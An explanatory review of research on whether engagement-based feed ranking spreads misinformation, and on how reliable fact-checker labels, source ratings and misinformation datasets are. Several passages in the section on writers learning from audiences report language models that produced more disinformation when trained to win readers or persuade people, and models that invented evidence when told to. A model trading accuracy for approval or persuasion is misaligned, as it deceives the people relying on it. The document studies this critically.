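If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and the best feed holds the user for five items, the loss is at most about 0.6, compared with a net value of around 5. How much engagement ranking harms users therefore depends on the content available. A platform can get some idea of what kind of content it has by asking users after a visit whether the time was well spent, and comparing the answers for long and short visits.

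None of this is directly about accuracy. It would explain false beliefs only if people preferred accurate items on reflection and false items were more moreish than true ones. Williams's account of the marketplace of rationalisations gives a reason to doubt that people prefer accuracy. Someone who wants support for what they already believe may think hard about a slanted article and still be satisfied with it.

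In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) suggests why ranking systems might favour impulse. Impulsive reactions are quicker and more frequent than considered ones, and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will then learn mostly about them. This is plausible for the training data, but Lerman offers an argument and no new measurements. Being easy to predict also doesn't give an item a high score, since a system that correctly and confidently predicts that nobody will like a post will still rank it at the bottom.

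### Adding likes to replies

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) look for a bias towards impulse in the step where X adds up its predictions. They count likes and reposts as quick reactions because each takes a single click, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment added) as thoughtful ones because the user has to write something.

X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A rise of 27 percentage points in a post's chance of a like could therefore offset a fall of one percentage point in its chance of a reply. This exchange rate was the same however likely people were to reply. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, and prove that any formula with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum.

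Researchers couldn't experiment on X itself, so they built a simulation by training a smaller version of X's 2023 ranking model on posts from a collection of 40 million about the 2024 US election. They labelled posts by the reputation of the linked websites, a method that could label only 2.2% of the collection. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies averaged 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, and 46% on mainstream ones.

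With the predictions held fixed, Li and Gao compared X's weighted sum with several alternatives. The most effective was a gate:

Gated score = weighted sum × σ((thoughtful part of the sum − θ) / scale)

The function σ gives a number between 0 and 1, which is below a half when the points from predicted replies and quotes are below the threshold θ, so a post can't rank highly on likes alone. The gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5% with a threshold of 1 and by 8% with a threshold of 2. These are relative changes, so a share of 20% would fall to 19% or 18.4%.

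Changing the weights had much less effect than the gate. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them increased the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to mainstream ones. Only 1% achieved even half of the gate's effect, and setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero achieved about 7%. X's 2026 weights, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, made no significant difference.

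It makes sense that removing likes and reposts did so little, because replies had such a large weight. Going by the average predictions that Li and Gao report, likes and reposts supplied only about 14% of a low-credibility post's score and 12% of a mainstream post's. Li and Gao also tested whether the gate works simply by exaggerating differences in predicted replies. They found that how far a post fell depended much more on its mix of reactions than on its total of predicted replies and quotes, so the mix does seem to matter.

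Li and Gao found that a weighted sum holds low-credibility posts back less than a gate would. Despite the study's title, this doesn't explain why misinformation would spread faster. Low-credibility posts in the collection got on average about a third as many impressions as mainstream ones, and the simulated version of X's formula also gave them less exposure. When Li and Gao say that the gate narrows the gap, they mean that it lowers low-credibility exposure relative to mainstream exposure, which widens the lead mainstream posts already had.

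The gate left the top tenth of posts unchanged and did most of its reordering in the middle. Li and Gao count this as an advantage, since a platform wouldn't lose engagement. But people mostly see the top of a feed, so they might not notice much difference in what they read.

The gate also doesn't pick out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write. Predictions of likes and replies contain little information about whether a claim is true. Li and Gao moved misleading posts further down by adding a text classifier with a small weight, but they trained it on only the 400 labelled posts and present it as a proof of concept.

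Li and Gao contrast their result with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who they say treat the bias towards impulse as intrinsic to engagement ranking. That overstates the claim, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement works well for some kinds of content. The real disagreement is over whether the type of reaction reveals the state of mind behind it. Li and Gao's remedy only makes sense if replies are mostly thoughtful. But an angry reply can take five seconds, and an article that someone thinks about for a week may get no more than a like. Platform staff made a finer distinction by treating long comments as a better sign than short ones.

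In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed full of quarrels that users can't stop answering would be very moreish, and Li and Gao's gate would let it through. The simulation can't show whether this happens, since its users have no welfare to measure. It shows that a platform can keep its engagement predictions and still change which content benefits from them. But it doesn't establish that the formula is the source of the bias, because people were already reacting differently to the posts.

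### Writers who learn from the audience

So far, the ranking system has chosen from a fixed set of items. But writers can also learn what gets a reaction and adapt their work, as news publishers did with Facebook. Researchers can reproduce this learning with language models in a laboratory and check how it affects accuracy.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each post, the model read a news article and wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between the versions. One training method taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the readers' comments. The models were instructed throughout to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the trained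 models' new posts against the articles.

In the most striking case, the trained Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the disinformation was minor, as when an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80.

The result for social media didn't replicate well when El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, income and similar facts. The table gives the relative change in the share of posts with disinformation.

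| Simulated readers | Model | Trained on preferred posts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | +139% | +189% |
| Biographies | Llama | −15% | −29% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | −12% | +77% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | −25% | −3% |

Disinformation fell in five of the eight cases, even though the trained models won more readers in all of them. Disinformation in election messages rose by about a quarter with the biographical readers but didn't change on average with the demographic ones. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in all eight cases, but in four of them the rise was smaller than the variation between repeated checks. Populist language in election messages rose most consistently, by 6% to 25% every time, but a populist message can be accurate.

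The abstract makes the trade-off look tighter than it is by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. El and Zou tested only the sales task on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. They acknowledge that human readers may know things that simulated readers don't, and could punish a writer who makes things up.

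*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after, and the researchers used a separate model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the persuading models. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

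One of their methods is almost exactly the selection problem in E = Q + S. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no detectable gain in persuasion.

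The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. They conclude that the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product than the cause of the persuasion, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of true ones.

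This could plausibly explain the negative correlation in the selection example. The correlation can arise when readers respond to something that tends to come with more errors, in this case a large number of specific claims, even if they have no taste for falsehood. The loss of accuracy was small for the Llama models but much larger in the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, where about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer ones may run short of true facts less quickly.

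*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compares models that argue for a conspiracy theory with models that argue against it. When the researchers let ordinary models invent evidence, they found no detectable difference in how far each side moved people's beliefs. When they told the models to be truthful, arguing for the conspiracy worked less well than arguing against it. A rule against false statements therefore seems to handicap the false side, while audience reactions alone may not. But the researchers only changed the models' instructions, and it isn't clear that the handicap would survive training that rewards a model for persuading people.

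## How accurate is what engagement-ranked feeds show?

To test whether engagement ranking makes real feeds less accurate, researchers would ideally rank all the posts a user could have seen, once by predicted engagement and once by another method, and have fact-checkers review the top of both lists. The main public studies each do part of this. One checks claims but has no second feed for comparison. Most of the others compare feeds, but they measure the reputation of the sources or how angry and divisive the posts are, rather than checking claims.

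### Checking the claims

The most direct evidence is in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). A group of fact-checkers and academics collected posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They mostly searched for keywords about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results such as celebrity gossip. They then drew 500 of the remaining posts per platform and country. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so the sample resembles what people saw rather than what they posted.

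Fact-checkers judged about 25% of sampled TikTok posts to be false or misleading, compared with about 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. When abusive posts are included, along with posts that support a misleading story without making an outright false claim, the figures range from 4% on LinkedIn to 43% on TikTok.

These figures cover topics that the researchers chose for their high risk of misinformation, not everything people see. Half of the keywords were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of false claims ("climate scam"). A feed mostly about football and friends' holidays would score much better. The figures also can't separate the effect of ranking from what people post and whom they follow, so TikTok's 25% might be due to its ranking system, its users or both.

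Science Feedback also found that accounts that repeatedly post misleading content got more engagement per post than credible accounts with similar followings, about ten times as much on X and eleven times as much on YouTube. Li and Gao cite a 2021 study by Edelson and colleagues with a similar result for Facebook. But ranking also affects engagement, because people can only like posts they see, so these ratios reflect both users' tastes and any boost from the platform.

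*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* (2025) comes closer to isolating readers' tastes. Across more than 10 million posts with news links from seven platforms in January 2024, it found that a user's links to lower-quality news sites consistently drew more engagement than the same user's links to higher-quality ones. One of the platforms, Mastodon, shows posts in chronological order, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on a ranking system. A system that learned from these reactions might therefore favour low-quality sites, unless another part of its formula counteracted this.

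### The reputation of sources

In early 2023 Twitter began releasing view counts for each tweet. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) used these counts for about 2.7 million tweets on Covid and climate change to test whether links to low-credibility sites got exceptional visibility. Li and Gao list it among the audits that found amplification of such content, but in their own election data, low-credibility posts got fewer impressions than mainstream ones. The two studies cover different topics and years, and may also use different measures. Both findings could be correct, because a small site can get far more views than expected for its audience size and still get fewer than CNN.

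An experiment that switched people's feeds found no clear difference in the reliability of news sources between algorithmic and chronological feeds. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave 243 American users of X a browser extension in late 2023. After a week of ordinary use, the extension showed each person only the algorithmic feed for one week and only the chronological feed for another, with the order assigned at random. News links appeared in 0.94% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 3.26% in the chronological feed. The sources in the algorithmic feed were less politically extreme. The researchers also call them "slightly more reliable" in the abstract, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

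If the algorithmic feed shows fewer links to news sites, and those sites are about as reliable, its users see fewer unreliable sites and also fewer reliable ones. That could leave them less misled or just less informed. Fewer than 2% of posts linked to a rated news site, and Wang and colleagues had no measure of reliability for the rest.

Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied the largest politics community on Reddit, where users post news articles and argue about them in the comments. Reddit ranked these posts by votes and age, in the same order for everyone, and had published the formula. Moehring could therefore compare posts that scored just above a competing post with posts that scored just below one. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments over the next 20 minutes by 43.6%.

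Moehring combined these estimates with the past comments of very active users and simulated other ways of ordering the top 25 posts. Publishers counted as credible if their combined rating from six organisations was above a threshold.

| Order of posts | Articles each user comments on | Share from credible publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's own | 54.0 | 79.0% |
| Random | 47.9 | 79.0% |
| Most engaging, same for everyone | 65.2 | 79.9% |
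| Most engaging for each user | 66.4 | 79.0% |
| Most engagement with credible publishers | 63.0 | 90.0% |

On average, personalised engagement ranking did not change the credibility of what users saw. But the share of content from credible publishers fell for 41.3% of users, in some cases by more than ten percentage points, and rose modestly for most of the others. The largest falls were among users who already commented more on low-credibility publishers. A simpler model covering more than 180,000 users gave a similar pattern.

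In the example where engagement was the sum of accuracy and sensational appeal, a single correlation determined whether ranking by engagement helped or hurt. Moehring's results suggest that the relationship between engagement and publisher credibility differs from reader to reader. A personalised system shows each reader more of what they respond to, so a platform that monitors only the average could miss the harm to readers who engage more with less credible publishers.

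In the simulation, ranking purely for engagement with credible publishers produced 5.0% fewer comments than personalised engagement ranking. A compromise raised the average credible share by 6.8 percentage points and reduced comments by 2.0%. These estimates come from a fairly clean setting, since moderators typically required each post to link to a news article and repeat its headline exactly. Feeds with memes, rumours and anonymous videos can mislead in more ways, and a credible publisher can also get a story wrong.

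### Anger and division

The best-known comparison of an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person's engagement-ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

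The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
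| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. The effect is clear, but the two feeds' ratings overlap a lot. GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets showed a similar pattern, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the participants' own politics.

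Readers slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but were less keen on the political tweets it chose. This is some evidence for the gap between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled, at least for politics. Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

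Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. Earlier ranking may also have shaped the chronological feed, as in other such studies.

None of these measures shows whether posts are true. An angry tweet about a real scandal, for example, can be accurate. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from an appendix to the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), which shows that accounts such as Reuters, the Associated Press, CNN and The New York Times appeared much less often in the engagement feed. This is consistent with the drop in news links that Wang and colleagues found later the same year. The appendix doesn't show whether the posts that appeared instead were false.

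### Values and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values, a broader question than whether they wanted to see a particular tweet. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model estimated which of these values each post expressed.

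For each person, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. But among those posts, X's algorithm tended to favour the ones that expressed other values, with a correlation of −0.15. The table gives the correlations by party.

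| Posts compared with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, X would learn to show them more such posts, which would prompt more replies.

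This is plausible, but the evidence on replies is thin. The engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, and slightly positive for Republicans. The posts people replied to matched their values less well than the posts they liked, but this doesn't show that people usually reply to posts they reject. A replication found the same gap between the parties, though the algorithm's choices were slightly aligned with Republicans' values. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test, and Epstein told reporters that the greater mismatch for Democrats might simply reflect more right-wing content on X.

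Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied on August 18, 2026 that this was "no longer true". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. In July, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code has only a fourfold increase for mutual followers, so "15x" may refer to the 15 points that X added to the reply weight.

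Bier supports part of Epstein and colleagues' explanation by conceding that angry replies were bringing people more of the same. But Bier published no data to support this, and X hadn't formally responded when Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* appeared. The change might well reduce quarrels with strangers, but a friend's false post could still benefit from the higher reply weight.

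### What Facebook saw from inside

Platforms can examine predicted engagement, which outsiders never see. Cunningham and colleagues report that an internal Facebook analysis in 2019 compared these predictions with the company's own quality scores. Items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be in the low-quality class. This comparison bears more directly on the question than one based on likes, because the value model adds up predictions. However, Cunningham and colleagues give no effect size, and a low quality score does not mean that a post is false.

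Copying may be part of the reason. In the same year Facebook found that administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for audiences such as African Americans and Christians. They mainly reposted content that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere, so their posts were selected for engagement before the ranking system processed them. Between 60% and 80% of the posts and links on Facebook's lists of its most-viewed content in 2021 and 2022 also failed basic checks, for reasons such as an anonymous account or unoriginal material, although a copied post can still be true.

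Many of the platform staff at the workshop had found negative correlations between engagement and quality at their own companies, which they described as large in some places and absent in others. The pattern was especially strong for posts that spread through long chains of shares, and several participants had found it stronger for politics and health. Facebook users' ratings of posts as good or bad for the world were consistent with this pattern among posts with the very highest reach.

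### Why chronological feeds can look worse

Two experiments seem to contradict all this. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline had a rate of "marginally abusive" views about 8% higher than other users. (They also saw far fewer posts, so they would have seen about a third fewer abusive ones in total.)

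Cunningham and colleagues point out that the engagement feeds in both experiments also contained quality terms. These can more than cancel the harm done by the engagement terms. As an illustration, suppose that predicted engagement E and quality Q both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.3. The platform ranks by

Score = E + wQ

where w is the weight on quality. In a chronological feed that picks posts regardless of either, average quality is 0. If the platform shows the top 10% of posts by score, average quality is:

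| Weight on quality (w) | Average quality of posts shown |
|---|---|
| 0 (engagement only) | −0.53 |
| 0.1 | −0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.36 |
| 1 | +1.04 |

With a weight of 0.5, an experiment would correctly show that switching to a chronological feed made quality worse. But this wouldn't mean that engagement is a good guide to quality, because ranking by engagement alone would have produced lower quality than either feed.

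Looking only at the posts that people saw creates the opposite error. Suppose that engagement and quality are unrelated among all candidates, and the platform again uses a weight of 0.5. Among the top 10% of posts, the correlation between engagement and quality will be about −0.63, because the lower a post's quality score, the more predicted engagement it needs to rank that high.

So comparing feeds can make engagement look too good, and comparing posts within a feed can make it look too bad. The second bias makes Facebook's 2019 finding harder to interpret, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the analysis covered all candidates or only posts that people saw. The workshop participants knew about this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship. Their access to data that could settle the question is a reason to take their view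 seriously, but nobody else can repeat their analyses.

Chronological feeds aren't a neutral sample of what people write either. They favour frequent posters and include posts that readers would soon vote down or ignore. Moehring left newest-first order out of the Reddit simulation because the top 25 posts exclude the many low-quality ones that such a feed would promote. Engagement ranking could therefore do better than a chronological feed by filtering out low-quality posts, and still favour the more misleading of two well-made posts.

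### How large is the gap?

No public study reports the difference in accuracy between an engagement-ranked feed and the same feed without the engagement terms. The difference in anger was about half a standard deviation on Twitter in 2023, and three-quarters for political tweets, but these figures do not measure falsehood. The average difference in the reputation of news sources is close to zero, both in Moehring's simulation and in the links Wang and colleagues collected, though it is much larger for some readers.

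A gap in accuracy seems most likely for politics and health. Health made up about 43% of the false or misleading posts that Science Feedback identified, although the choice of keywords affects that share. Facebook and two other platforms at the workshop had changed their ranking for political and health content, which suggests that they saw cause for concern in their own data.

To measure the gap, an outsider would need the candidates that users never saw and their engagement predictions and quality scores. Platforms don't release these, and most of them resist much smaller requests. Science Feedback used the European Union's Digital Services Act to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language, and only LinkedIn supplied it.

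## Can experts and fact-checkers supply the labels?

Much of the evidence on real feeds depends on someone's judgement of what is false or unreliable. A platform could also train a model on these judgements and use its predictions as quality scores. The model would learn the experts' consistent mistakes too, so its scores would depend heavily on how good their labels are.

### From a judgement to a score

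Fact-checkers usually give a verdict on a single claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". These are the most precise labels, because somebody has looked into the claim itself, but they take a lot of work. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collects 118,112 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published over thirty years, whereas a large platform may have billions of items to choose from.

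Software can extend these verdicts by finding posts that repeat a checked claim, or by predicting verdicts on new claims from their wording. Both methods lose precision. A search for repeats can catch a post that quotes a claim to rebut it, and a prediction about an unchecked claim may be little more than a guess. Standardising the verdicts also introduces errors. Altuncu and colleagues trained a model to sort verdicts into six standard ratings, and it got about 15% of its test cases wrong. Some organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain, publish sentences instead of ratings. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study of fact-checkers, notes that a sentence can specify which part of a claim is false, but a ranking formula would lose that detail because it needs a number.

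A rating of a whole source covers much more because it applies to every article on the site, including future ones, so a platform can use it as soon as a story appears. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing ratings to cover 24,000 web domains in more than 100 countries. But a site's best and worst articles get the same rating, and source ratings don't help with posts that don't link to a rated site, which included most of the election posts Li and Gao studied.

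Google takes a third approach for its search engine, paying thousands of people to rate search results using long written guidelines. These cover matters such as the expertise and reputation behind a page. Google says it uses the ratings to evaluate changes to its ranking system, not to move individual pages up or down. Raters can apply the guidelines to almost any page, including one that makes no checkable claim, but they mostly judge signs of quality and don't investigate each fact.

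*Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers* (2024) tested a language model on a checklist of this kind. The model agreed with human annotators on whether an article opened with facts and whether it attacked someone, and showed fair agreement with them on bias and sensational language. An article could do well on all four criteria and still make false claims.

### Do fact-checkers agree?

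Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, another American site. Of the 11,639 claims Snopes checked between 2016 and August 2022, software matched 749 to a claim PolitiFact had checked. The two sites gave 521 of these (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
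|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims weren't quite the same | 57 |
| Snopes wrote "Unproven" and PolitiFact wrote "False" | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The contradiction was over a column by the politician Ben Carson, who wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes took this to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American.

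One contradiction in 749 is impressively few, but the labels would be less consistent as training data because a model receives the rating without the explanation. When Lee and colleagues merged the ratings into "real" and "fake", the sites still differed on about a quarter of the matched claims, though some of those matches weren't the same claim. The verdicts also aren't fully independent. Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a story that the rapper DMX had a Covid vaccination days before a heart attack. PolitiFact rated the story false three days later and cited the Snopes article.

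Other studies report very different rates of agreement between fact-checkers. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports 95–100% agreement on claims in advertisements from 2008 and 2012. Altuncu and colleagues cite one study in which two American fact-checkers agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims, and another, of five Brazilian organisations, that found agreement on 97 of 142. Lee and colleagues note that the American pair agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on claims in between.

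Agreement also seems to be lower when researchers choose the items. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a study in which three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users of X had questioned, and agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts to judge claims in news reports written by AI, and found an agreement of 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' explanations showed that they mostly differed over how strictly to judge. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could know of the same government statements and disagree about whether they add up to "most".

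Fact-checkers therefore seem fairly reliable on clear falsehoods, which makes their labels useful for demoting hoaxes. The labels are much noisier for the exaggerations and half-truths that a news-ranking system would also have to rank.

### Which claims do they check?

Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how Full Fact does this and says that the claims it selects aren't a random sample of public debate. Fact-checkers also don't publish the results of every investigation.

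Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claims. Altuncu and colleagues found only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims that more than one organisation had checked, though their strict matching method probably missed some. Organisations overlap far more on broader stories. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports that only 22% of the political narratives it examined were checked by just one organisation. Several organisations tended to cover the most prominent stories and those easiest to debunk. Researchers can only compare verdicts where fact-checkers overlap, so high agreement may partly reflect easy claims.

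The choice of claims also affects how many turn out to be true. About 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's were "True" or "Mostly True". Wack and Warren looked at posts on X from early 2026 where users had replied to ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post was true. Of the 19,042 posts that got a clear answer, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. Grok's answers aren't ground truth, and people mostly ask about posts they doubt, but this share is much higher than either fact-checker's.

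The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong depends on how common false claims are in the material it checks. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In an archive of 1,000 claims, of which 850 are false, it flags 680 false claims and 15 true ones, so about 2% of its flags are wrong. In a feed where only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong.

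A platform could correct for this if it knew the share of false claims in its feed, which it could estimate by having fact-checkers review a random sample. It would still have few confirmed true claims to learn from, so these labels are better suited to demoting posts than to promoting them.

### Do ratings of sources match?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, together covering 11,520 domains. Three came from the rating organisations NewsGuard, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. The others were the Iffy list of unreliable sites, scores from a group of professional fact-checkers, and a set compiled by academics. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of the weakest may be artificial, because the researchers converted the Iffy list into scores by giving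 full marks to every unlisted site.

The table shows some of their ratings on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

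The raters largely agree on how sites rank, with exceptions such as the left-wing site Common Dreams. They agree much less about where "unreliable" begins. Many researchers use NewsGuard's threshold of 60 out of 100. At the equivalent score of 0.60, Fox News would pass on Ad Fontes Media's rating and fail on NewsGuard's, which was 0.57 at the time. The same threshold would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated, but only 29% of Ad Fontes Media's. Much of that gap may come from which sites each had rated, since most of the 60 on the fact-checkers' list were low-quality. A platform would therefore do better to use the ratings as a sliding scale than to block every site below a fixed score.

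Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one score, which should cancel out the quirks of individual raters. They acknowledge that combining them can't remove a bias that all the raters share. The Chicago Tribune, which ran the misleading headline about a doctor's death after vaccination, has a combined score of 0.87.

### Scoring well without checking facts

Researchers train and test misinformation classifiers on collections of labelled claims. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 of these datasets and examines the quality of 45.

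Many claims couldn't be assessed as written. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Eight experts reviewed 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and an AI annotator reviewed 8,700. Each found that at least half of the claims couldn't be assessed without a web search. In most of the datasets, more than a quarter couldn't be assessed even with one.

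A model can still score well on such data if something other than truth predicts the labels. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, two widely used collections of tweets, each tweet has an identification number that reveals roughly when it was posted. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the first three digits of that number. Its F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

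The classifier used the tweets' dates and none of their text. Dates are enough to separate true stories from false rumours if the dataset takes each from a different month. GPT-4, given the text and allowed to search the web, scored only 58% on Twitter15 and 49% on Twitter16. A researcher comparing scores would therefore choose the date-based classifier, even though it would be useless on new tweets.

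Individual words can also predict the labels. In the TruthSeeker2023 dataset, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, as are those with the words "vaccines" and "Pfizer", while tweets with "marijuana" tend to be labelled true. A model trained on this dataset could learn to label an accurate report that Britain had authorised Pfizer's vaccine as false. A platform that used this model to rank posts would demote whole subjects.

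Bad labels can also make a good model look worse than it is. PolitiFact rated one statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the dataset kept only the statement, which was true on its own. Thibault and colleagues had two experts read 100 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the label in one of the PolitiFact-based datasets. The experts judged the model's reasoning valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. They initially agreed only 60% of the time, so their judgments are also uncertain.

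### Language models as raters

A language model could give a verdict on far more posts than fact-checkers could read. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Standard models without outside sources had an F1 score of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, and web search helped moderately. The best model reached 0.90 when it was given summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

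But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the rating. That would help catch old falsehoods when they recur, but it isn't evidence that a model can judge a new claim. The low scores probably understate the models' ability, because the models had to reproduce PolitiFact's exact rating, and the line between "False" and "Pants on Fire" depends on how ridiculous a claim is as well as on the facts.

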